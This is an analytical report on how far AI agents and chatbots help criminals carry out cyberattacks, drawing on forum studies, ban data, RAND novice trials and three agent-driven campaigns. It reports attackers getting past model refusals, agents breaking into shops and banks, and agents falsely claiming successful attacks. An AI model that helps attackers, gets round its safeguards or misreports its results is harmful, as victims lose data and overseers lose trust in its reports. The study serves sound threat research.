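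One man wanted software for denial-of-service attacks and clearly didn't understand how it worked. The model built a basic version, and he seemed to have control of nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then started treating his requests as suspicious and refusing to help, so he had to argue with it whenever something needed fixing. The researchers didn't find out whether he made money. He could have rented a booter for a few euros, so it is hard to say that AI added much to the harm he could do.

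Another operator knew a lot about sending email in bulk but was a weak programmer. He told the AI to build a system that would send messages to tens of millions of old addresses and record which ones still worked. Without the AI, he would probably have needed to hire a developer to build it. But the signature that proves who sent a message failed throughout the period, Gmail began to limit his mail, and the AI spent much of its time fixing its own mistakes. Cisco Talos still judged that AI had greatly extended what he could do.

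A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn publicly available exploit code for a web framework into a system that stole passwords and access keys. The researchers rated the attacker an intermediate operator with novice to intermediate programming skill. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. This was an old method used at a larger scale, since the flaw was public and the targets had little in common beyond being exposed.

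The more skilled groups did much better. One group built a set of specialised agents that could run an attack without human help, from finding the target to keeping access, and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. By contrast, a Brazilian tester who had to ask how to run the code AI wrote for him tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login.

The researchers concluded that what people can achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Beginners could produce malicious programs that ran, but couldn't improve or update them.

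Cisco's researchers were much more pessimistic about safeguards than Hughes and colleagues. Most of the attackers in the logs got past refusals easily, while forum members complained that this was getting harder. One explanation is that people who failed early left no malicious project for Cisco's researchers to find. Another is that many of these attackers asked for ordinary programming, which gives little reason for a refusal. Cisco sells security products and could gain from alarming its customers, although its conclusion about beginners is not alarming.

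### Why the evidence on beginners differs

All three sources indicate that most criminal use of AI follows old methods. On the people claim they seem to disagree.

| Source | People covered | Period | What the researchers could see | Finding on unskilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What members wrote about AI | They gained little and preferred ready-made scripts |
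| Guru and colleagues | Banned Claude accounts with enough detail | March 2025 to March 2026 | Requests to the model | Skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score |
| Cisco Talos | Attackers who left logs behind | Published August 2026 | Instructions, programs and some results | They built tools that worked badly |

Much of the difference comes from who gets into each group. Forum posts include many beginners who tried AI briefly and went back to downloaded scripts, and many skilled criminals who use it only for harmless-looking tasks, such as writing a customer database. Anthropic's data on banned accounts includes few of either, because the beginners quit quickly and the skilled criminals give Anthropic little reason to ban them.

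Some of the trouble also comes from the word "skill", which can mean skill at a trade or at programming. The man with the email system was an expert in his trade but a beginner at programming. On a forum he would pass for an experienced member whom AI had made more productive. Someone rating his technical skill from his conversations with Claude might put him near the bottom, making him look like a novice whom AI had made dangerous. If many of the low-skilled accounts belong to people like him, the weak correlation is compatible with the forum study. The people claim then depends on whether he could have run the same campaign before AI, perhaps by paying a programmer.

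The difference in dates explains less. The main forum sample ended in December 2025, just before criminals took up AI coding in large numbers, while Anthropic's data run three months longer. If timing were the main reason, beginners should have been doing better by the summer of 2026. But in the second forum sample they were still complaining in July, and Cisco's researchers, some of whose logs come from 2026, found the same limits. The second sample is small, though, and a language model chose 548 of its 575 threads. The model tended to pick long discussions of coding, so it may have missed beginners who were doing something else.

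The three teams also measured different things, so they could judge the same person differently and all be right. A novice who builds a crude but working botnet controller can get a fairly high score from Anthropic, since the model did most of the work and the potential impact is serious. Cisco's researchers would note that he can't maintain it, and forum members would tell him to rent one. Measuring the uplift requires knowing what he would have achieved with the scripts and services already on sale. A controlled comparison such as RAND's trial with novices comes closer to measuring this than logs or forum posts can.

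## A trial of novices with chatbots, and its repeat with agents

Logs and ban records can't show what the same attackers would have done without AI. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by randomly assigning volunteers to do the same tasks with or without AI. Random assignment tends to spread skill and patience evenly between the groups, so the group without AI gives a fair estimate of what the other group would have managed without it.

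Such trials have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running them. Criminals don't volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them. People in the group without AI can cheat by opening a free chatbot, whereas a patient can rarely get an experimental drug outside the trial. Participants know which group they are in, so those with AI may try harder because they expect it to work. A company can also change its model halfway through a trial. One researcher designing a cybersecurity study noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests.

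### What the 2025 trial found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned a trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest worked without AI.

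The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants prove they have broken into a practice system by finding text hidden in it. They formed three chains of increasing difficulty, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. The chains covered moving around networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours for the harder chains.

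| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. Chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size, though AI may still have had an effect.

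Suppose that half of the 157 were novices, about 39 in each group, and that 8 completed the easiest chain without AI and 15 with it. These counts are invented to match the 18-point gain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38. A trial of that size would miss a real 18-point gain more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 96 novices in each group.

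The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker, because both figures are uncertain. With groups of this size, the 13-point difference between them could be off by about 30 points in either direction, so the trial can't show whether unskilled people gain more than skilled ones.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative. Chatbots of 2025 clearly didn't enable ordinary volunteers to usually finish a difficult attack in a day. But even if all 78 or so people with AI had failed, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%, which would be nearly 400 of 10,000 would-be attackers. A success rate too small for a trial to detect could therefore matter a good deal to the people claim.

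The speed figures cover only people who finished, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable. AI may have helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up. If so, the true gain in speed was larger than the measured gain.

### Getting started and getting through

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't make them better at every later stage. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, in which AI would help throughout.

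The difference matters because an attack can fail at any stage. Suppose an attack has six steps and a novice has a 70% chance of passing each one. The novice completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% on the first step only, the overall success rate becomes 15%. If it raises the chance to 80% on every step, the rate becomes 26%. Onboarding uplift alone therefore does little to help a novice finish a long attack, although it may lead more people to try one.

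Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times. A real attacker would also risk losing the account, but could switch to an open-weight model. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will pass such models around without guardrails, like script kiddies' tools. The refusals that slowed volunteers in 2025 may therefore be a temporary obstacle.

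### A second trial, with simpler tasks

In a smaller human study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight tasks that a beginner might realistically attempt and divided each into steps to measure partial progress. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, using either code from mid-2025 AI models or only the internet.

With the AI's code, they got 0.88 of a step further on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A separate analysis of the effect on each task also found a benefit, but it wasn't significant. It estimated a 59% chance that someone with the code would do better than someone without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Eight tasks are too few to estimate that chance precisely.

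Weaker performers seemed to gain most. Among people who did tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the best performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who did badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time anyway.

The result is compatible with RAND's, because counting steps picks up progress that counting finished attacks misses. Both trials suggest that 2025 chatbots helped beginners get somewhat further, but an extra step does no damage unless the attacker eventually completes the attack. The models seldom refused to help in this study, so the refusals RAND's volunteers met may not be typical of simpler requests.

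### The re-test with agents

In June 2026, RAND published a second report on the same exercises, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the exercises to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that showed no meaningful knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a program had stopped responding.

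These models were sold to the public, unlike Claude Mythos Preview. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices and technical users could not do with 2025 chatbots. They add that unskilled people will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

The re-test wasn't strictly an uplift study, because no novices took part and there was no control group. But the earlier trial had already shown that almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI, so if novices can start the agent and let it run, nearly all of their success on those chains is uplift. The re-test didn't show whether novices could do this. A beginner might misread an error or stop too early, while RAND's researchers knew that every exercise had a solution.

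One result may also overstate the agents' ability, because at least one run didn't start from scratch. During the tests, a model found and used the progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. The researchers treat this as a warning to owners who clean up only partly after a break-in.

The re-test supports the people claim more directly than anything in the forum posts or banned accounts. Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit, so script kiddies could not attack them. An agent that writes its own exploits can. The harm would still come through old methods, as the method claim predicts, but new people would cause it. A press report, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026), describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which a beginner's agents broke into 14 companies. He left holes in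 his own work, though, and nobody knows what he could have done without the agents.

### Helping a person and doing the task

RAND's re-test used newer models and had them run commands themselves as agents. In the first study, volunteers had to type questions into a chatbot and carry out the answers. The re-test can't separate the effects of these two changes, but a university hacking contest helps, because people and agents there used the same models.

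Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants a chat assistant running Claude models and recorded 2,299 messages over 24 hours. Every contestant had AI, so the study doesn't measure uplift, but it does show how they used it. Many had planned to work with the assistant step by step, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution.

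When the assistant suggested a command, the typical contestant ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds. Hardly anyone rejected a suggestion, so contestants were mostly passing text between the model and the computer, which slowed the exchange. People with little experience of AI also wrote vaguer requests, and they succeeded in 27% of their tasks, compared with 62% for experienced users.

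During the contest, the researchers also gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents, each run with three of the same Claude models. The best run scored 4,900 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Another run used Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's volunteers had as a chatbot, and would have come fifth. So at least part of the jump between RAND's two studies probably came from letting the model act directly instead of through a novice. But the model mattered too, because the same agents did badly with a weaker one.

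*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Some people in the contest used the assistant as a substitute for thinking, but one participant with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking it to explain things, applied the lessons to the next challenge, and finished second among the complete beginners. That person gained some skill, whereas someone who starts an agent and waits for the result gains only an ability to attack that lasts as long as their access to the agent.

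Whether AI assists or does the work itself also affects who benefits. AI that only assists favours people who already know what they are doing, because the result depends heavily on the user. If it does the work, a beginner's result can approach an expert's, at least on tasks that the agent can complete alone. Evidence from larger competitions is mixed on which is happening. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box in November 2025, with 120 teams using agents and 958 human-only teams. Among teams using AI, the less skilled did worse than the experienced.

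Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, gives other figures from the same event. Across the whole field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. The best human team finished all 36 challenges and the best AI team finished 32. Because teams were not assigned to use AI, the larger overall ratio doesn't establish that ordinary teams gained most from it. Teams that chose to build an agent were probably more committed than the average entrant, which would inflate the ratio most where many entrants barely tried.

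Who chooses to use agents also matters for the claim about people. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, only 54 teams registered agents, but they included 17 of the top 25, so the teams that least needed help were the most likely to have agents.

Expertise still helps in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and left Claude to work out how. Users who knew their field got more work out of each instruction, although people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. In an exercise, someone else has already decided what to do, but a criminal would have to choose which company to attack and what to steal, or leave those choices to the agent.

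### How quickly the first result aged

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and the re-test on 25 June. The first report was already out of date as a guide to current models when it came out, since the second describes what models could do in April. Such delays are hard to avoid because a trial takes months to recruit for and run. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't easily repeat a trial with a new model, because they need new people each time.

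AISI estimates models' "time horizon", the length of cybersecurity task they can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that the horizon for tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. At the newer rate, the horizon would more than triple in the eight months between August 2025, the date of the best chatbots in RAND's trial, and April 2026.

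Spending more on computing can also make up for a user's lack of skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

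A null result can also come from flaws in the models that developers later fix. Another trial in 2025 found that chatbots gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory biology, and some readers blamed the novices' lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, only 29 of the 60 people who had requested materials used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, partly because the chatbots had given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

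For cyber misuse, the 2025 trial is good evidence about chatbots in 2025 but poor evidence that novices will keep failing. A finding that AI helps novices should stay true for longer, since criminals will seldom choose a worse model than the one in the trial.

### What the exercises left out

Every exercise was built to have a solution, so a participant who got stuck knew there was a way in worth looking for. Someone attacking real networks may spend hours on a company that has patched everything, and has no hidden text to find as confirmation of having reached what matters.

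The practice systems also had no staff who might notice strange logins and shut the attacker out. Sperisen and colleagues think that exercises against passive targets are close to saturation, meaning the best agents solve nearly all of them, and that future tests need active defenders. Those tests will cost more, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are. AI may also help defenders, which an exercise with only an attacker can't show.

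Participants didn't have to choose a target, sell stolen data, persuade a company to pay or avoid arrest. These tasks limited the Uber intruders more than finding passwords did, and an agent's success at breaking in is weak evidence of how well it would do them. The trial may also understate what some people can do. A motivated criminal has weeks instead of eight hours, can learn from each failure, and needs only one approach to work, while RAND tested three.

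Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability test has to be combined with evidence on whether attackers will adopt the tool and how much harm they could do with it. The forums are a useful check on adoption, since beginners there were still complaining about AI in July 2026, three months after agents could solve all of RAND's exercises.

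## AI agents sent against known weaknesses: three campaigns

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were giving AI agents a goal and letting them run against real companies, as RAND's researchers had done against practice systems. Three campaigns left unusually full records. An operator in southern China let an agent choose its own targets, criminals sent agents against online shops by the hundred, and an attacker took customer data from South Korean banks. The first two records include failed attempts, which seldom appear in forum posts and police cases.

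### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported in 2026 on a Chinese-speaking operator based in Zhuhai, China. The operator ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands on a computer and receive instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The researchers recovered one long session, dated 7 May 2026, and found no instructions from the operator after the first.

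The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications that had a serious published flaw. It downloaded someone else's exploit and used FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, to find 84 installations. One was running a vulnerable version, but the exploit also required one of two settings, and that machine had neither. The agent noted that 84 installations were too few to be worth more effort and looked for a more widely used product.

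The agent compared the number of installations in ten product families, then searched GitHub for popular exploit code from that year. It chose n8n, a program companies use to automate routine office work. The exploit combined two flaws, one that exposed files and one that let an outsider run code. n8n's makers had already fixed both, and the agent correctly identified which older versions were still vulnerable.

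| Stage | n8n installations |
|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet worldwide | 647,017 |
| In China | 25,209 |
| Sampled by the agent | About 100 |
| Probed to find the version | About 40 |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 |
| Breached | 0 |

The exploit worked only if the owner had published a form that let anyone upload a file without logging in. One of the three vulnerable machines had forms, but they all required a login. The agent then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and had found no open form by the end of the record.

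Unit 42 describes the margin of failure as narrow, because only the owners' settings prevented a break-in. The sample is too small to show whether the margin was narrow. An agent that fails on all 100 targets could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 750 vulnerable machines in China. The true rate could also be close to zero, and the 100 targets may not have been typical.

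The company also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual work in minutes. That estimate seems too high for about 100 addresses, since an ordinary script can read a version number in a second or so and the operator already had such scripts. But a script couldn't have recognised that the first product was a dead end, picked another and read the exploit's conditions. Some early Metasploit users moved from exploit to exploit by hand in much the same way.

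### What the operator did by hand

The same operator had more success without the agent. Using FOFA, custom scanning scripts and published flaws, the operator took data from three organisations through Citrix NetScaler, a device that manages remote access to company networks. The NetScaler flaw let an outsider read part of the device's memory, which the operator searched for the tokens that keep users logged in. The operator attacked a Malaysian government body this way over several days. The operator also ran commands on 11 machines running Marimo, a data analysis tool, and tried to get into nine web servers and three remote-access gateways, without confirmed success.

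Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and automated work. Fourteen confirmed successes would be about 3% of that total, but the operator also attacked an unknown number of machines on a list that was deleted before the researchers arrived.

The campaign doesn't show that people are better at this than agents, because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets, and the operator spent days on some of them. AI may also have helped with the manual work. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, but had switched off the logs that would show what it did. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

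The operator had also built a service that collected reports of new flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts through Telegram. Unit 42 doesn't establish that these alerts led to the NetScaler attacks, but if they did, AI helped most by pointing a competent attacker to newly disclosed flaws.

This case counts against the people claim because the operator was a self-described security researcher who could break in without an agent. It fits the method claim because every flaw was already public. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and one of the flaws was in its own firewall software. The operator had copied exploit code for that flaw, but the code didn't work and there is no sign that anyone ran it.

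### Fifty dollars per break-in

Cairn is a free program that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. A user gives it a starting point and a goal. The agents write each fact they find on a shared board, along with what they plan to do next, and the user can add hints. Cairn's author said on X that it was not designed for hacking, but the design suits hacking well.

In September 2026, Gambit Security reported that criminals attacking online marketplaces had used Cairn and Hermes. Users control Cairn through a web page, so Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at NorForge, a company that works on containing AI agents, searched for these pages with search engines that index internet-connected machines (*Inside Cairn*, 2026). Most of the control pages he found for AI tools required a login, but some of the Cairn pages didn't. He judged that more than 20 of these open pages belonged to criminals.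 Others belonged to legitimate security testers, who had left their clients' weaknesses publicly visible.

Fourteen of the criminal pages, holding more than 1,100 projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation that wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what is almost certainly the same operation. The operation started on 25 September, and by mid-October its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated the cost at roughly $5,000.

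Sanabria gives the cost as $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful break-in, with a 90% failure rate. All three figures match the Reuters numbers, since $5,000 spread over 1,200 attempts is $4.17 each, $5,000 spread over 100 successes is $50 each, and 100 successes in 1,200 attempts is a failure rate of about 92%. The $4.17 is much less exact than it looks, because it comes from round numbers and an estimated bill. The failure rate may also be a little too high. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so some attempts counted as failures may have been unfinished.

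At 23 hours each, a hundred break-ins add up to 2,300 hours of work. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 500 hours, so nearly five agents must have been working day and night on the successful attacks alone. The computing cost at most about $2 for each of those hours, and less if the hours spent on failed attacks are counted. Few people who know how to hack would work for that little, although Sanabria calls the campaign inefficient and relatively expensive for what it achieved, since a skilled hacker would have found many of the flaws much sooner.

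### How unskilled the operators were

Sanabria thinks the operators knew almost nothing about hacking. Some gave Cairn a goal of two or three words, such as getting credit cards or cryptocurrency, and the agents found some. The operators also left their own control pages without a password. Reuters reports that one operator stole a large collection of card data and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

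The busiest operation fits this description less well. It took a list of shops with between 200,000 and 1.5 million visits, used a program to confirm that a visitor could place an order, and then automatically fed the shops to Cairn as projects. Its instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters but outlined its preferred tactics. Whoever set this up understood which shops were worth robbing, even if an AI wrote the software. Like the man whose mass email system Cisco's researchers found, the operator may have understood the crime without knowing much programming. The number of people involved is also uncertain. Reuters describes one hacker, while Fagerland refers to a cluster of activity and sometimes to a group.

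Nobody knows whether these people were breaking into websites before they had agents. If they were, the extra break-ins are automation by existing attackers. Otherwise, nearly all of the 100 break-ins count as evidence that AI lets new people carry out attacks.

### Elementary flaws that nobody had listed

According to Sanabria, most of the flaws the agents used were kinds that developers have long known how to prevent. Some sites had interfaces that responded to requests without checking for a login. Others let new users open an account with far too many privileges, or accepted an uploaded file that gave the attacker control of the server.

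Fagerland was more impressed by some of the work. In one case the agents found nothing wrong with a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel, spotted a subtle weakness in how it handled data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had made the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff." The agents' report may be wrong, since agents have claimed false successes before, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

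Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent that tries 1,200 sites will mostly find simple mistakes and occasionally something harder. Even the simple mistakes are hard to classify. A published flaw in n8n is a known weakness, because the owner had a patch to install. A missing login check in one shop's own software wasn't on any public list, and the shop probably didn't know about it. Strictly, it was a zero-day, although any competent tester would have found it.

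Carlini, Nasr and colleagues expected models to find easy bugs like this one in products with few users. This kind of attack is decades old, so these break-ins still support the method claim. But a shop can't protect itself from them just by installing patches promptly. Somebody also has to test its software, which many small owners could skip in the past because hardly any attackers would have bothered to look.

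According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, a lower cost per target would expose smaller organisations to attack. The Cairn victims suggest a slightly different pattern, since two smaller businesses confirmed breaches but the best-known victims were large companies with a neglected site. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attackers had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier.

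### The South Korean banks

AI agents also appear to have reached peripheral systems at several South Korean financial companies, in breaches that first came to light on 30 September 2026. Within a week, officials said they believed the attackers had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI agents to test systems for weaknesses. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that the breaches had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories.

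Smalley calls the attacks the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That depends on how one counts, because the 2025 espionage group also targeted banks. Anthropic didn't say whether any banks were among the handful of targets the group broke into.

The next day the security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes what CrowdStrike found on servers connected with the campaign. One internet address, which linked the attacks CrowdStrike examined, hosted a copy of ARTEX and an open folder containing instructions for Claude Code. Those instructions included a second address, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held records of the attacker's conversations with the AI.

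The attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services, with a DeepSeek model doing most of the reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, can run other companies' models, and for additional sessions in it the attacker used models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and from xAI, the developer of Grok. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, notes that the published findings don't identify the model behind the remaining sessions. It is therefore unclear how much Claude itself contributed, though headlines named it as one of the tools.

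At one bank, the attacker broke into a service that brokers use to check loan progress, and at another, a system that supports employees working on their phones. Shinhan reported that the breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. Together, they would account for nearly all of the 68,000 in the early count.

By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, according to Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*.

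### What is known about the bank attacker

Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, told Moon that the tools found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web page that should accept only ordinary text. Security researchers have known of SQL injection since the late 1990s. Meyers also said the affected systems were poorly secured in general, and he thought some companies had tested their central banking system but not the systems around it.

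So the kinds of attack were old, but the public accounts don't show whether any individual flaw was new. If the broker service ran on software written for one bank, the flaw probably wasn't on any public list, as with the Cairn shops. If it ran on a product that many banks buy, other customers would need a patch.

Several other points are still only alleged or inferred:

- CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and was after money.
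- AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. That rests on personal details someone typed into a Claude Code session, which CrowdStrike thinks are likely the attacker's own. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) still called the hacker unidentified.
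- Officials found 33 internet addresses connected with at least 12 countries. One person renting connections could account for all of them, but so could several attackers.
- CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached, so it isn't safe to blame one person for all 16 incidents.

Moon asked Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, and he answered, "All of it." This is a very strong version of the people claim, from someone whose company had read the attacker's logs. The company's report was more cautious, and described AI tools used "alongside traditional offensive capabilities". Free programs have automated SQL injection since the 2000s, so a patient beginner could already have attempted parts of this. An agent adds the work between the steps, which here meant finding the forgotten broker service, noticing that a form was badly written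 and deciding what to try next. AI probably made the difference in this case, but the published evidence doesn't show what the attacker could have done without it.

### How South Korea responded

President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and that people could now hack easily without special skills. He promised staff and money to limit the damage, and the National Office of Investigation set up a team of 28 investigators. Coker reports that the Financial Services Commission warned customers of the affected companies to watch for phishing and loan scams. Much of the harm may still come from these scams, since a caller who knows someone's income and recent loan application can make a convincing offer to refinance the loan.

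The banks promised to spend more on security systems that use AI. Meyers agreed that they needed such defences but told Moon that they should also fix the basic gaps, which means testing employee systems and broker connections as well as core systems. CrowdStrike would benefit from either kind of spending, but his advice follows from how the attacker got in, because a bank can't protect a system it doesn't test.

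### What AI changed in the harm formula

The three campaigns supply some of the figures that the harm formula needs.

| | Zhuhai agent session | Largest Cairn operation | South Korean breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets tried | About 100 running n8n, after 84 running Langflow | More than 1,200 sites | Not published |
| Break-ins | None | More than 100 | Incidents at 16 companies, by one or more attackers |
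| Success rate | 0% | About 8% | Unknown |
| Known loss | None | Mostly unknown | Data on roughly 100,000 people |
| Computing cost | Not published | About $5,000 | Not published |

The number of targets changed most. One operation worked on over a thousand shops in three weeks, giving some of them a day of attention each. Agents have made this individual attention cheap, but this is still not a scalable attack in Herley's sense. An agent has to read and reason about each site afresh, so attacking 2,400 sites would cost about twice as much as attacking 1,200.

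Cost may explain why the operators were still selective about their targets. Attacking all 25,209 Chinese n8n installations at $4.17 each would have cost about $105,000, and Unit 42 thinks the agent sampled 100 of them to save computing power. The Cairn operation filtered its target shops by traffic. Conventional scanning is still far cheaper than using agents to find machines with one known flaw, so a sensible attacker would scan first and send agents only to the promising ones. If model prices fall, attackers will have less reason to filter.

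AI also reduced the skill required. In the Cairn and Korean cases, the agents supplied knowledge that the operators seem to have lacked. The Zhuhai operator already had that knowledge and mainly saved time.

The success rate is harder to judge. Only 8% of the Cairn attempts had succeeded, which is evidence against the idea that an agent can break into anything. But that is some 14 times the rate of the French-speaking attacker in Cisco's study, who relied on one public exploit and got data from only about 0.6% of the listed targets. The two campaigns chose their targets differently, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with the method. The gap is also consistent with an agent that spends hours looking for any mistake being more effective than a script that checks for one.

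None of the three campaigns produced a documented profit. Under Herley's condition, the largest Cairn operation breaks even if the average break-in brings in $50 after the cost of turning access into money. That is a small amount, but the operation seemed to be collecting access to use later, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data it had taken. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the logs from the Korean attack showed no specific plan for making money, though the attacker may still have wanted to. The attacker asked an AI to find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data, but would still have needed to find a buyer. Getting paid can also take time, as it did for the pair who robbed Uber, who negotiated for three weeks.

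Gambit Security documented agent-driven attacks that took more, breaching 25 companies and stealing at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. The loss per success can therefore be large when agents reach payment data. A hacked support site for kitchen appliances is worth very little, so 100 break-ins could do more or less damage than one, depending on the targets.

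### Staying hidden, and who gets caught

Using an agent made it harder for the operators to hide. The Zhuhai operator had been careful, emptying exploit folders after use and sending some traffic through a proxy. Then the agent, carrying out a request sent by Telegram, started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of an empty one. This exposed passwords for AI services, target lists and session logs to the open internet. A person working by hand would have left fewer records and might not have made that mistake.

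The open Cairn pages also exposed the victims. They listed companies' weaknesses, passwords and keys, which any other criminal who came across a page could have used. Sanabria adds that a more capable group could have taken over the agents or stolen what they had collected. A careless operator can therefore cause harm that doesn't show up in their own results.

Attackers' carelessness is also a large part of why these cases are known. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, published by the security company Hunt.io, describes another operator whom researchers found through an open folder in July 2026. Cisco's collection of attackers' logs depended on the same kind of mistake. The operator in the Hunt.io report used eight published flaws, including Shellshock, from 2014, and got into a university's campus-card system. One agent wrongly reported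 that an attack had worked, and the system kept assigning work based on that report even though more than 27 later tests failed.

None of these studies covers people who put a password on the control page. Fagerland found that even among the control pages that a search engine can find, most asked for a login. He saw no obvious sign of government hackers, but pointed out that they probably know how to secure a control page.

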